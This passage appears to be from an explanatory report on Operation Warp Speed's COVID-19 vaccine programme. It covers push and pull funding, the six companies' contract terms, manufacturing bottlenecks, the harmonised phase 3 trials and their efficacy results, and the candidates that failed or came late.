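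Both groups of economists recommend that governments pay for manufacturing capacity itself, because building a factory is more predictable than completing a trial and a buyer can check whether the factory has been built. A buyer that orders only doses may have to wait behind many other buyers.

### Push and pull funding

A government can pay for early capacity through push or pull funding. With push funding, it pays for work as it is done, whether or not the product succeeds, so the government carries the risk of failure. With pull funding, it promises to pay only if the product succeeds and is delivered, so the firm carries that risk and will want a price high enough to make up for it.

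Ahuja and colleagues compare push and pull funding with an example. Two firms can each spend $400 million on a factory for 100 million doses, or $4 a dose. One firm's vaccine has a 20% chance of success and the other's has a 5% chance. With push funding, the government pays $800 million for both factories. With pull funding, which pays only if a vaccine succeeds, the first firm needs at least $20 a dose to break even, because 20% of $20 is $4, and the second needs at least $80.

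If the government knew each firm's chances, it could offer them different prices, and its expected bill would still be $800 million. But firms know their own prospects better than the government does, and the likelier winner has no reason to admit that it would accept less. If the government has to offer both the same price, that price must be $80, and the expected bill becomes

(0.20 × $80 × 100 million) + (0.05 × $80 × 100 million) = $2.0 billion.

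The first firm receives $1.6 billion of the total for a factory that cost $400 million. This overpayment grows as the portfolio widens, because the least promising candidate sets the price for all the others.

Under push funding, a firm that can reclaim all its costs has little reason to keep them down or to stop when its vaccine starts to look hopeless, and firms with no realistic chance will apply for the money. In mid-2020 Ahuja and colleagues therefore advised governments to cover 85% of the cost of capacity and have firms pay the other 15%. Successful firms would earn their share back through a bonus on the first courses they delivered after approval. This arrangement would discourage hopeless applicants and reward speed.

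Athey and colleagues calculated how large the bonus would have to be in the United States. In their calculation, each firm builds enough capacity to supply 250 million people in three months, which costs $10 billion, and puts in $1.5 billion of its own money. In a portfolio of five candidates, the weakest has an 18.4% chance of success. To break even, its maker needs a bonus of $1.5 billion ÷ (0.184 × 250 million), or about $33 a course. In a portfolio of 15, the weakest has a 9.2% chance, so the bonus doubles to $66 a course for every successful firm.

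Relying more heavily on pull funding raises the total cost. In Ahuja and colleagues' worldwide version, the expected bill is $350 billion when governments pay 85% of capacity costs in advance, and $418 billion when they pay about 70%. (The paper gives the lower share as 60%, but its totals fit 70%.)

Operation Warp Speed followed part of this advice. It used mostly push funding for five of its six candidates but never offered a bonus open to all of them. Ahuja and colleagues think stronger rewards for speed might have led firms to build more capacity and deal with supply bottlenecks sooner, but they acknowledge that several vaccines received regulatory approval without such rewards.

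### The six production awards

Between March and November 2020, the government awarded about $12.8 billion to develop, manufacture and buy the first 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of the contracts. The table shows each company's main production award, which was for 100 million doses, and the payment and termination terms that the auditors summarised.

| Company | Date in 2020 | Award | What triggered payment | What allowed the government to terminate |
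|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July | $1.95 billion | Delivery of doses after an EUA or licence | Pfizer stops development for reasons listed in the agreement, or the FDA revokes the EUA and is unlikely to restore it |
| Moderna | August | $1.2 billion | Milestones, with no EUA needed | Moderna fails to get an EUA, or the government chooses to end the contract |
| Janssen | August | $1 billion | Milestones, with no EUA needed | Janssen stops development for listed reasons, the FDA revokes the EUA, or Janssen fails to correct serious manufacturing faults |
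| AstraZeneca | October | $1.2 billion | Milestones, with no EUA needed | The FDA halts trials for a set period or revokes an EUA, AstraZeneca stops development, or the government judges it in its interest |
| Novavax | July | $1.6 billion | Milestones, with no EUA needed | The government judges it in its interest |
| Sanofi | July | $1.8 billion | Milestones, with no EUA needed | The government judges it in its interest |

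The six awards add up to $8.75 billion. The $12.8 billion also includes money for development, such as Moderna's April award for its trials. Dividing each award by 100 million doses does not give comparable prices, because AstraZeneca's agreement with the army's purchasing organisation (Army Contracting Command, 2020) paid for phase 3 trials as well as doses. Janssen's vaccine also needed only one injection, so its doses were enough for twice as many people as the others.

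The government could limit its losses by terminating a contract, but it would still have to pay something. Ending Janssen's contract would have meant paying the full price of any finished doses and a share of the price of unfinished ones. With Novavax and Sanofi, the government would have had to negotiate a fair payment for work already done. Defence officials told GAO that these terms allowed them to increase or reduce their reliance on each company as they learned about its vaccine.

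Officials also prepared for a company abandoning a working vaccine. Every company except Pfizer agreed to license its formula and know-how if it went bankrupt or chose to stop production for business reasons, so that another manufacturer could supply the government. This right did not cover a company that wanted to continue but had trouble with quality or output, which was probably more likely. Officials also recognised that teaching another firm to make the vaccine might take so long that it would be wiser to buy a rival's doses.

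### Pfizer's contract and Moderna's

Pfizer and Moderna both had mRNA vaccines in phase 3 by the end of July, but their contracts divided the risk very differently.

Pfizer signed its agreement on 21 July. Under the terms in Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020), the government would pay $19.50 for each dose delivered after the FDA had authorised or licensed the vaccine. It did not pay for research, trials or equipment, and it got little control in return. It received weekly production reports but had no rights over Pfizer's inventions and could not order the company to stop work unless a law or court required it. The agreement described Pfizer's efforts as "aspirational in nature" and freed the company from liability if it failed to produce an authorised vaccine.

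If the vaccine had failed, Pfizer and BioNTech would have lost everything they had spent on developing it and preparing to make it. The government would have paid at most $97,500 in administrative fees, but it would not have received the doses it was counting on.

Moderna's contract with Army Contracting Command (2020) followed in August. The price was $12.25 a dose, plus $3 if the vaccine had an EUA or a licence by 31 January 2021. The government agreed to advance up to $601.4 million, about half of the basic price, as Moderna reached production milestones, and to deduct this money later from its payments for delivered doses. If the vaccine failed, the government stood to lose whatever it had paid, and might have owed more for work in progress. Moderna would have lost any production costs the government did not cover, along with its expected sales.

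Economic theory suggests that a contract like Pfizer's should be the more expensive one, and if both vaccines succeeded, it was. A hundred million doses cost $1.95 billion from Pfizer and $1.525 billion from Moderna, including the bonus. The comparison looks different before the results are known. Suppose that each vaccine had a 22% chance, and that a failure would come after Moderna had collected all its milestone payments, with no refund. The government's expected payments are then

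Pfizer: 0.22 × $1.95 billion = $0.43 billion

Moderna: (0.22 × $1.525 billion) + (0.78 × $0.601 billion) = $0.80 billion.

On these assumptions, Moderna's terms are cheaper only if the chance of success is above about 59%. Including the money Moderna had received for its trials would raise that figure. This doesn't contradict Ahuja and colleagues, who object to offering every firm the same high price. The government negotiated with Pfizer separately, and Pfizer accepted a price that would not have covered its risk if it had expected no other sales and had only a 22% chance of success. But Pfizer could expect to sell the vaccine around the world, and it may have rated its chances higher than the economists did. How much Pfizer needed the programme, if at all, is disputed.

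Few of the other developers could have accepted such terms. Officials told GAO that the interim payments helped Moderna with its cash flow, and a programme that paid only for delivered doses would have favoured companies rich enough to finance their own factories. The government also got more for its money from Moderna. It could send staff into the plants, and it held four options, each to buy another 100 million doses at $16.50 a dose. It used the first on 11 December, a week before Moderna's vaccine was authorised.

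The Pfizer agreement said the government could order up to 500 million more doses, but only if Pfizer consented to each order. The government bought a second 100 million under a new contract on 22 December. According to the Department of Defense, Pfizer promised to deliver at least 70 million of them by the end of June 2021 and the rest by the end of July.

Moderna qualified for the bonus by receiving its EUA on 18 December. The bonus was $3 a dose, or $6 a course, far less than the roughly $1,000 at which Athey and colleagues valued a three-month gain. It depended only on the date of authorisation, so it gave Moderna no reason to build a larger factory or deliver sooner.

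### Making the doses

Vaccines are made in two main stages. A plant first makes the active ingredient in bulk, which for these vaccines was mRNA, adenovirus or spike protein. A "fill-finish" plant then puts the vaccine into sterile vials.

Pfizer did all of this for the American market in its own plants, while the other companies hired contractors. Hiring a contractor requires a technology transfer, in which the developer teaches the contractor's staff its process and shows that they can make the same product. Pfizer had to do something similar to bring the process that BioNTech and its partners had developed in Europe to the United States.

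The companies often hired the same contractors. Emergent BioSolutions made bulk vaccine for Janssen and AstraZeneca, and Fujifilm Diosynth made it for Novavax and Sanofi. Catalent filled vials for Moderna and Janssen. The portfolio was therefore less varied in its factories than in its platforms, and a problem at one plant could delay two vaccines, as contamination at Emergent later did.

Most of the world's vaccine capacity was already in use before the pandemic, and fill-finish plants were particularly scarce. Staff at one plant told GAO that they waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. Money alone could not solve such problems quickly, so officials gave practical help as well:

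- The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction, including two new production suites at one site. It also supervised seven agreements to expand capacity, some of them with makers of glass vials and of the nutrients used to grow cells.
- The Defense Department lent 16 people to two plants as quality-control staff until the plants could hire their own. Some were still at Emergent's plant in March 2021.
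- The State Department speeded up visas for foreign technicians who had to install and certify equipment, and customs officials hurried shipments through.
- BARDA found one company an extra manufacturing partner, and drew up a list of critical supplies that all six candidates needed.

Under the Defense Production Act, a supplier must fill orders with a priority rating before unrated ones if it could not otherwise deliver the rated orders on time. A rating moves a customer up the queue but does not increase what the supplier can make. Suppose a supplier produces 1,000 disposable reactor bags a week, and a vaccine maker with a rating orders 800. That leaves 200 for all the other customers. If a second rated vaccine maker also wants 800, the supplier cannot fill both orders that week, and one of the vaccine makers has to wait or accept less.

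By the spring of 2021 all six candidates had priority ratings. Most of the companies told GAO that the ratings had helped keep their supplies coming. GAO describes harm to other medicines rather than to rival COVID-19 vaccines. Janssen warned that rating several companies at once could cause shortages of other life-saving drugs and encourage hoarding, and officials confirmed that the ratings were starting to crowd out other producers, including makers of seasonal flu vaccine. The health department replied that enormous global demand was the main cause. Both explanations are plausible, since global demand created the shortages and the ratings affected who went short.

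Some shortages were unrelated to priorities. A fire at an American factory delayed one raw material by 4 to 10 weeks, and an explosion at a foreign factory forced its owner to move production to another country. Officials thought the vaccine companies already held enough of the material to avoid near-term trouble.

### How many doses arrived

The programme's goal was 300 million doses, but officials worded the deadline in different ways. At the launch in May, they set a date only for the first doses. When the government announced the Pfizer agreement, it aimed to "begin delivering" 300 million doses by the end of 2020, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *BARDA, DoD engage Pfizer for millions of COVID-19 vaccine doses*. In an August article, Slaoui and Hepburn allowed until the middle of 2021 for all 300 million, although the Pfizer announcement could easily have been taken as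 a promise of that many doses that winter.

By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million target. That was 32% of the combined 200 million doses that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to supply by the end of March. GAO found that the programme had not yet met its production goal and that early deliveries had fallen short of the expectations officials had set.

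Part of the shortfall came from backing several vaccines at once. The government had ordered 600 million doses from the six companies in its first round of contracts, but only Pfizer and Moderna had emergency use authorization at the end of January. Other companies were also making doses but could not release them. A government that backs several candidates has to order far more doses than it expects to use.

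The rest came from the difficulty of increasing output, since factories start slowly and improve as their staff learn the process. Pfizer and Moderna had to release about 16 million doses a week to reach 200 million by the end of March, but they averaged about 8 million until mid-February. From 22 February to 29 March the average rose to 24 million a week, including Janssen's newly authorised vaccine, and the total reached 226 million. At that rate the total would pass 300 million in the second half of April, later than anyone expecting the doses in winter had hoped but well before the middle of the year.

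### What early production speeded up

Because companies had made doses during the trials, the first Americans received Pfizer's vaccine on 14 December, three days after the FDA authorised it. Ahuja and colleagues assume that deliveries would have started three months later without early investment. On that basis, they calculated in early 2021 that the United States would have enough vaccine for 70% of its population by July 2021 instead of October. The country would have reached that point in March if it had bought as much capacity as their model recommended.

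These dates are rough, because the three-month delay is an assumption and the American figures include AstraZeneca's vaccine, which the FDA had not authorised. The programme also does not deserve all the credit, since Pfizer built its capacity at its own risk. Still, the gap between July and March suggests that the size of the factories mattered at least as much as starting them early.

Early production could not speed up the trials, and the rush may have reduced output. One company told GAO that the emergency left it no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it chose the dose most likely to work among those that people tolerated well, knowing this might be more than they needed. If half the amount had been enough, the same supply of active ingredient would have made twice as many doses.

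The government spent far less on preparing to give the injections than on making the vaccine. States and local authorities had about $340 million to prepare, less than 3% of the $12.8 billion for the first 600 million doses. Of that $340 million, $140 million was not due until the day after vaccination began. In January 2021, health officials complained to GAO that they often did not know how many doses would arrive, or when. By 27 March, vaccinators had reported using about 148 million of the 181 million doses delivered.

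## July 2020 to February 2021: testing the candidates against a common standard

Phase 3 trials would determine which of the six vaccines people received, and programme officials wanted comparable results. Five of the developers therefore used a largely shared trial design, with help from the programme and NIH. Pfizer ran its trial without that help.

### Separate trials with a shared design

A single trial, with volunteers receiving one of several vaccines or a common placebo, would have given the cleanest comparison. With 15,000 people in each arm, testing five vaccines this way requires 90,000 volunteers, compared with 150,000 for five separate trials that each have their own placebo arm.

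The programme's scientists decided against testing the candidates in a single trial, partly because the candidates would not be ready at the same time. Moderna's trial began in July 2020 and Novavax's in late December. The scientists also doubted that the programme could manage such a large trial, with several arms. In addition, a company applying to the FDA has to submit its trial results along with its manufacturing data, which is simpler if it holds both.

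The planners settled on what they called harmonised trials. Each company ran and was responsible for its own trial, but all the trials were randomised, used a placebo and had closely similar main endpoints. (An endpoint is the outcome researchers count to judge a vaccine, in this case mainly COVID-19 with symptoms.) The planners also chose trial sizes that should give a final answer within six months.

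NIH merged its existing clinical research networks, including one built for AIDS research, with military and veterans' hospital sites to form the COVID-19 Prevention Network, which recruited volunteers alongside the companies' contractors. Staff used county-level case counts and forecasts to pick places where the virus was likely to spread. The programme also set up a common set of laboratory antibody tests so that researchers could compare results across companies. Researchers hoped to find an antibody level that predicted protection, which might let them judge later vaccines without another trial of 30,000 people.

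All the vaccines were tested in much the same way, but no trial randomly assigned volunteers between rival vaccines such as Moderna's and Janssen's. The trials could therefore show whether each vaccine was good enough, but were much less suited to showing which was best.

### One monitoring board for several companies

In a blinded trial, neither the volunteers nor the staff who assess them know who received the vaccine, so a data and safety monitoring board watches for harm. *Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials* defines such a board as a group of experts independent of both the sponsor and the trial sites. The board sees the results for each arm while the trial is running. *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials* explains that the board may also examine efficacy at points fixed in advance, in case the evidence for or against the product is already overwhelming.

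Each trial usually has its own data and safety monitoring board, and the boards do not see one another's data, according to *Securely sharing DSMB reports to speed decision making* (Dilts, Harrell and colleagues, 2022). NIH instead set up one board for all the trials the programme supported. For example, if one of 15,000 people who received Janssen's vaccine developed a rare nerve disorder, that could easily be chance. If another case then appeared among people who received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also uses an adenovirus, a board that saw both trials would have more reason to worry than two boards that each saw only one.

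In October 2020 Janssen paused injections after a volunteer became seriously ill, and resumed once the data and safety monitoring board and the FDA had reviewed the case. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced 79% efficacy, and the board objected that the company might have used outdated information. NIH made the objection public within a day. AstraZeneca published a fuller analysis that week showing 76% efficacy.

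Pfizer designed and ran its own trial, analysed the data itself and had a separate independent board. It combined all three phases in one continuous study. Pfizer counted cases that began at least 7 days after the second injection, while Moderna counted them from 14 days. Along with a positive test, Pfizer required any one symptom from a list, whereas Moderna required either two general symptoms, such as fever and headache, or one respiratory sign. These differences probably mattered little, because Pfizer had to satisfy the same regulator as the other companies.

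### The FDA's bar and the November election

FDA guidance published in June 2020 required a COVID-19 vaccine to show at least 50% efficacy in its trial, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 30%. The interval is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, and it narrows as cases accumulate. In a trial with arms of equal size, a vaccine with a measured efficacy of exactly 50% would need about 150 cases to pass.

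For an EUA, GAO explains, a company needs evidence that its product may be effective and that the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA said it would want more for a COVID-19 vaccine, namely phase 3 results that showed safety and effectiveness in a clear and compelling manner. Because this higher standard was FDA policy and not a legal requirement, the public had to trust the agency to keep to it.

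The FDA was only partly independent of Operation Warp Speed, since it belongs to the same health department that ran the programme. Marks, who had helped to propose the programme, withdrew from it in May 2020 and went back to overseeing vaccine reviews. Career scientists at his centre did the reviews, a committee of outside experts discussed each application in public before the FDA decided, and the programme's leaders had no vote.

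That separation came under strain before the presidential election on 3 November. President Trump said repeatedly that a vaccine might arrive by then, and in August he accused people at the FDA of slowing the trials to hurt him. The agency had also damaged its reputation. It had authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 patients and then revoked the authorisation, and its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, had overstated the benefits of blood plasma treatment. Marks told Reuters that he would resign if the agency approved an unproven vaccine.

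On 8 September the heads of nine vaccine companies jointly pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA. The signatories included every company behind the programme's six candidates. They had a commercial reason to support strict standards, since a vaccine that people distrusted would sell badly and one company's bad vaccine could have hurt the others. The pledge had no means of enforcement, but the other eight companies would have seen if one broke it.

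The FDA then drafted guidance that companies should also follow volunteers for a median of at least two months after the final injection, meaning that at least half had to be followed for that long. The period had a medical basis, since most side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks before the FDA published it on 6 October. Trump called it a political attack.

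The rule also made authorisation before the election practically impossible. For Pfizer to meet it by election day, 3 November, half its volunteers would have needed their second injection by 3 September and their first by 13 August. Its trial had opened only on 27 July. Moderna's injections were a week further apart, so its deadline for the first injection would have been 6 August.

### Why the trials ended when they did

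A vaccine trial can measure efficacy only when volunteers fall ill, so companies decide beforehand how many cases will trigger an analysis. The date of that analysis depends on how quickly the disease spreads.

In Moderna's trial, COVID-19 struck the placebo group at a rate of 56.5 cases per 1,000 people per year. Among 15,000 people, that is

15,000 × 0.0565 ÷ 12 = 71 cases a month.

At that rate, 150 cases take a little over two months to appear. With a quarter as many infections, they would take more than eight months. The wave of infections in late 2020 shortened the trials by months, and the programme had helped by placing trial sites where it expected outbreaks. Moderna's first analysis, on 16 November, covered 95 cases, 5 of them in vaccinated people, as HCPLive's *Moderna Reports 94.5% Efficacy with Its COVID-19 Vaccine* reported. By 30 November, when the company applied for an EUA,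 it had results on 196 cases.

A trial of a very effective vaccine also needs fewer cases to show efficacy. If only 1 of the first 20 cases is in the vaccine group, the lower end of the confidence interval is about 67%, well above the FDA's 30% minimum. The mRNA vaccines could have passed the efficacy test with a fraction of the cases they eventually had, but safety follow-up took longer.

Pfizer had planned its first analysis at 32 cases. In late October it decided to drop that analysis, and discussed the change with the FDA. Its head of vaccine trials, William Gruber, told STAT that the company left volunteers' swabs in storage during the discussions instead of testing them. When the laboratory resumed testing, it found 94 cases. Pfizer announced on 9 November, six days after the election, that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. An earlier analysis might have produced good news before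 the vote, but not an authorisation, because Pfizer did not have the required safety data until mid-November.

### Calculating efficacy

Efficacy compares how often people in the two groups become ill:

efficacy = 1 − (rate of disease in the vaccine group ÷ rate in the placebo group).

Pfizer recorded 8 cases in its vaccine group over 2,214 person-years, the total time for which it observed the volunteers. The placebo group had 162 cases over 2,222 person-years. The rates per 1,000 person-years are 3.6 and 72.9, so the efficacy is

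1 − (3.6 ÷ 72.9) = 0.95, or 95%.

When the vaccine and placebo groups are nearly equal in size, the case counts alone are enough to estimate efficacy. For Pfizer's trial, 1 − 8/162 also gives 0.95. The statistician Senn (2021) puts this in terms of probability. If the vaccine did nothing, a randomly chosen case would be equally likely to come from either group, but only 8 of the trial's 170 cases (4.7%) came from the vaccine group.

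An efficacy of 95% means that the vaccine reduced the risk of falling ill by 95%, not that 5% of vaccinated people fell ill. During the trial, only about 0.04% of vaccinated people did, compared with 0.9% of those who received placebo. Both rates depended on how much virus was circulating.

AstraZeneca's efficacy can't be calculated by comparing case counts directly, because its trial gave the vaccine to two volunteers for every one who received placebo. The analysis included 17,662 people in the vaccine group, of whom 73 fell ill (0.41%), and 8,550 in the placebo group, of whom 130 fell ill (1.52%). Comparing those percentages gives an efficacy of about 73%, while comparing the case counts alone would give 44%. The published figure, 74%, also takes account of how long each person was observed.

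### Five results

The AstraZeneca figures in the table come from the trial that Falsey and Sobieszczyk (2021) reported. The company ran it at 88 sites, according to the American College of Cardiology's *AZD1222 (ChAdOx1 nCoV-19) COVID-19 Vaccine Safety and Efficacy* (2021). The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' summary of Janssen's trial, *Safety and Efficacy of Single-Dose Ad26.COV2.S Vaccine against Covid-19* (2021), gives results for cases that began at least 14 days after the injection, which the table uses, and for those that began at least 28 days after. Counting from 28 days barely changes overall efficacy, at 66.1%, but raises efficacy against severe disease from 76.7% to 85.4%.

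| Developer | Start and location | Volunteers (vaccine to placebo) | Cases counted from | Cases, vaccine v placebo | Efficacy (95% interval) | Severe cases, vaccine v placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 27 July 2020; US and five other countries | 43,548 (1:1) | 7 days after dose 2 | 8 v 162 | 95.0% (90.3–97.6) | 1 v 4 |
| Moderna | 27 July 2020; US | 30,420 (1:1) | 14 days after dose 2 | 11 v 185 | 94.1% (89.3–96.8) | 0 v 30 |
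| AstraZeneca | 31 August 2020; US, Chile, Peru | 32,451 (2:1) | 15 days after dose 2 | 73 v 130 | 74.0% (65.3–80.5) | 0 v 8 |
| Janssen | 21 September 2020; US, South Africa and six Latin American countries | About 44,000 (1:1) | 14 days after its only dose | 116 v 348 | 66.9% (59.0–73.4) | 14 v 60 |
| Novavax | 28 December 2020; US, Mexico | About 30,000 (2:1) | 7 days after dose 2 | 14 v 63 | 90.4% (82.9–94.6) | 0 v 4 |

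All five vaccines comfortably exceeded the FDA's June 2020 efficacy standard. Even for Janssen's vaccine, the lower bound of the confidence interval was 59%, almost twice the FDA's 30% minimum. The FDA authorised Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines in December 2020 and Janssen's on 27 February 2021. AstraZeneca and Novavax did not have results from these trials until later in 2021, and Sanofi and GSK did not start a phase 3 trial until May 2021.

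### Why the table is not a ranking

The trials took place at different stages of the pandemic. Pfizer and Moderna collected most of their cases before new variants were common. Janssen's trial overlapped with theirs, but according to NEJM Journal Watch, most of its South African cases involved the variant B.1.351, later called Beta, and most of its Brazilian cases involved the P.2 lineage. Most of the viruses sequenced in Novavax's trial were variants, chiefly Alpha.

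Variants could greatly affect a vaccine's measured efficacy. Novavax's vaccine was 90% effective in the United States and Mexico, but only about 51% effective against Beta among people without HIV in a smaller South African trial. AstraZeneca's vaccine had an estimated efficacy of 10% against Beta in South Africa, but the confidence interval ran from −77% to 55%, so the vaccine might have done nothing or worked moderately well.

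They do not fully explain Janssen's lower figure, however. Its efficacy was similar across countries, and in the United States it was 72% from 28 days after the injection, still well below Moderna's 94%. The companies defined a case differently, since Janssen's main result covered moderate and severe illness, and Janssen gave one injection where Moderna gave two. The gap was probably real, though a trial that randomly assigned people to one vaccine or the other could have measured it properly. Given these differences, AstraZeneca's 74% and Janssen's 67% are too close to rank.

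The trials usually recorded too few severe cases to compare how well the vaccines prevented severe disease. Pfizer's trial had 1 severe case in the vaccine group and 4 in the placebo group, which gives an efficacy of 75%, but the uncertainty interval runs from below zero to 99.5%. Moderna's trial had 0 in the vaccine group and 30 in the placebo group, which is much stronger evidence of protection. Pfizer's vaccine may have been just as good at preventing severe illness, but its trial had too few severe cases to establish that.

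### Steps overlapped and steps kept

Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies normally complete in sequence. At least half of the six companies told GAO that they had not completed certain animal studies before their first human trials. They ran these studies alongside the trials or relied on earlier work with the same platform. One company decided that it did not need a separate toxicology study for COVID-19 because more than ten previous studies of its platform had raised no safety concerns. The FDA's June guidance allowed companies to use such knowledge where it was scientifically sound.

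Every company that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 had done so before completing its phase 1 trial. One company said it reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks before moving on, instead of the six months it would normally take. Shortening the review did not require fewer volunteers or weaker evidence, although reviewers in a hurry might miss something.

The companies still ran small trials first. Moderna's phase 1 trial had 45 volunteers in three groups, who received 25, 100 or 250 micrograms. Four people in each of the two lower-dose groups were vaccinated first, and researchers started the highest dose only after everyone in those groups had passed their eighth day without triggering a halt. Three of the 14 people who received a second injection of 250 micrograms had severe reactions. The 100-microgram dose produced a strong antibody response without that problem, and Moderna took it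 into phase 3.

The randomised phase 3 trial was the most expensive step and the hardest to do without. CureVac, a German company outside the programme, developed an mRNA vaccine that encoded the same stabilised spike as Pfizer's and Moderna's, but in 2021 it reported an efficacy of only 47%. The vaccine used a lower dose, 12 micrograms, and chemically different mRNA, though researchers could not say for certain why it did worse. A government that had authorised it without a phase 3 trial because the first two mRNA vaccines had worked would have bought a much less effective vaccine.

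### What remained unknown at authorisation

The December authorisations were based on a median of about two months of follow-up, so nobody knew how long protection would last. A later report on Pfizer's trial, *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021), found that efficacy declined gradually, from 96% in the first two months after the second dose to 84% after four months. Moderna's vaccine was still 93.2% effective at a median of 5.3 months, according to *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*.

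Authorisation made longer comparisons difficult. According to an FDA review, Pfizer began telling eligible volunteers on 14 December which injection they had received, and offered the vaccine to those given placebo. Leaving them unprotected during a deadly winter would have been hard to justify, but researchers lost the control group they needed to measure protection over the planned two years.

The trials also left open whether vaccinated people could pass on the virus. Pfizer and Moderna counted people who felt ill and then tested positive, so their case counts would normally have missed infections without symptoms. Blood tests can reveal such infections afterwards, but those results came later. Scimex's *Large trial suggests AstraZeneca COVID-19 jab is safe and effective* reported that the vaccine was 64.3% effective against infection, compared with 74% against symptomatic disease. Effectiveness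 against infection still does not measure transmission, since infected people differ in how much virus they spread.

Very rare harms were beyond the reach of any trial of this size. With about 19,000 vaccinated people under observation, the chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes 1 person in 10,000 is

1 − 0.9999¹⁹'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.85.

The chance of seeing at least one case falls to 17% for a side effect that strikes 1 in 100,000 people, and a single case would not show that the vaccine caused it. In January 2021, American monitoring systems reported severe allergic reactions at a rate of 11.1 per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. The rare clotting disorder linked to the adenovirus vaccines also became known only after millions of people had received them.

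The trials provided the least evidence about the groups they excluded. In the four trial plans GAO examined, these were generally children, pregnant women and people with certain unstable illnesses, as is common in initial phase 3 trials. Giving single doses would have let the scarce supply reach twice as many people, but the FDA could not say how well one dose of either mRNA vaccine would protect them over time. By early January, 98% of Pfizer's volunteers and 92% of Moderna's had received both doses on schedule, and researchers had followed most of the others only briefly.

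## From December 2020: the candidates that failed, stalled or came late

On 11 December 2020, the day the FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine, Sanofi and GSK announced that their candidate had produced a weak immune response in older people. None of the four non-mRNA candidates became a major vaccine in the United States.

Operation Warp Speed's plan was broadly to back several vaccines and drop the ones that failed. In practice, the government kept supporting Sanofi's vaccine after it had fallen behind, and companies and regulators ended most of the other unsuccessful vaccines, often because the mRNA vaccines had already met demand.

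### The two protein vaccines

Sanofi and GSK gave 441 healthy adults one or two injections of vaccine or placebo. Sanofi (2020) reported that volunteers aged 18 to 49 produced about as many neutralising antibodies, the kind that block infection, as people who had recovered from COVID-19. Volunteers over 50 produced too few. Antibodies rose measurably in 89.6% of the younger group but in only 62.5% of people over 60, who were most at risk from the disease. Each dose probably contained too little spike protein, since the group given the highest concentration responded best.

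The companies planned a new trial with a higher dose and delayed expected delivery from mid-2021 to the last quarter. Sanofi could then no longer meet the programme's requirement of an efficacy result by mid-2021. The government could have ended the contract, but BARDA supported the new trial instead. In July, Sanofi (2020) had reported a government commitment of up to $2.1 billion, including 100 million doses. Continuing was reasonable in December 2020, when vaccine was very scarce and a higher dose seemed likely to solve the problem.

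The phase 3 trial began in May 2021, and Sanofi was still waiting for results that November. Meanwhile, Sanofi (2021) expected to produce about 500 million doses for other vaccine makers, including up to 200 million at a plant in New Jersey. In February 2022 the companies announced an efficacy of 58% against symptomatic disease. The European Commission authorised a version based on the Beta variant in November 2022, but Sanofi gave up that authorisation in March 2024 for commercial reasons, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Withdrawal of the marketing authorisation in the European Union* (2024). The FDA never authorised the vaccine. In May 2024, Sanofi (2024) agreed to pay $500 million upfront for a licence to sell the programme's other protein vaccine, made by Novavax.

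Novavax's vaccine worked well, but the company struggled to manufacture it. Trouble scaling up production delayed the start of its American phase 3 trial by about three months, to late December 2020. The trial succeeded, but during 2021 Novavax repeatedly postponed its application to the FDA because it could not yet show that its tests reliably measured the vaccine's strength and purity. A company that uses several plants needs such tests to prove that every plant makes the same product.

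In August 2021 Novavax disclosed that the government would not pay for more production in the United States until the company and the FDA had agreed on those tests. This was the closest the government came to stopping any of the six candidates. Novavax eventually met the requirement, and the FDA issued an EUA on 13 July 2022, 19 months after Pfizer's. The government ordered 3.2 million doses that month, although its 2020 agreement had been for 100 million. In May 2025 the FDA granted a full licence, but only for people aged 65 and over and for those aged 12 to 64 with a condition that raises their risk.

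### Were Merck's vaccines in the portfolio?

Neither of Merck's two vaccines was formally part of the programme, although lists of its failures often include them. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) states that BARDA, not Operation Warp Speed, supported the candidate Merck was developing with the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative. BARDA made its award for that candidate in April 2020, a month before the programme began.

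The sum was also smaller than the $38 million that press reports usually give. Merck's chief executive, Frazier (2020), explained in a letter to Senator Richard Durbin that about $27 million of the $38 million supported the vaccine, which used the same engineered virus as Merck's Ebola vaccine. The other $11 million paid for a study of COVID-19 patients. Merck had no federal funding agreement for its second candidate, which used a weakened measles virus.

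Merck's vaccine is easily mistaken for one that Operation Warp Speed funded, because the programme had reserved two places for replicating vectors and Slaoui's unnamed seventh vaccine resembled Merck's. Perna (2021), in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response*, still described the plan for two such vaccines to senators in February 2021. Merck did receive Operation Warp Speed money, but for a COVID-19 treatment. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the government was paying the company about $356 million to speed up the treatment's production.

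Merck itself ended both of its vaccine projects on 25 January 2021. Merck (2021) reported that the immune responses in its phase 1 trials were weaker than those seen after natural infection or reported by other developers. The success of rival vaccines had raised the standard that Merck's had to meet. The company had taken most of the financial risk. By September 2020 it had spent about $800 million on the two vaccines and an antiviral drug, and was already preparing factories to make hundreds of millions of vaccine doses.

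Merck and Sanofi both had disappointing early results within about six weeks of each other. Merck, which was spending mainly its own money, stopped, while Sanofi tried again with government funding. Economists had warned that firms which can reclaim their costs have little reason to abandon a weak product, and the contrast fits that warning. But Sanofi also had a specific fault it could correct, so the two cases can't show how much the funding mattered.

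BARDA soon agreed to provide Merck with up to $268.8 million to use its factories for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and other COVID-19 medicines, Scrip reported in *Merck & Co. Will Manufacture J&J Vaccine, Other COVID-19 Medicines Under BARDA*.

### The two viral-vector vaccines

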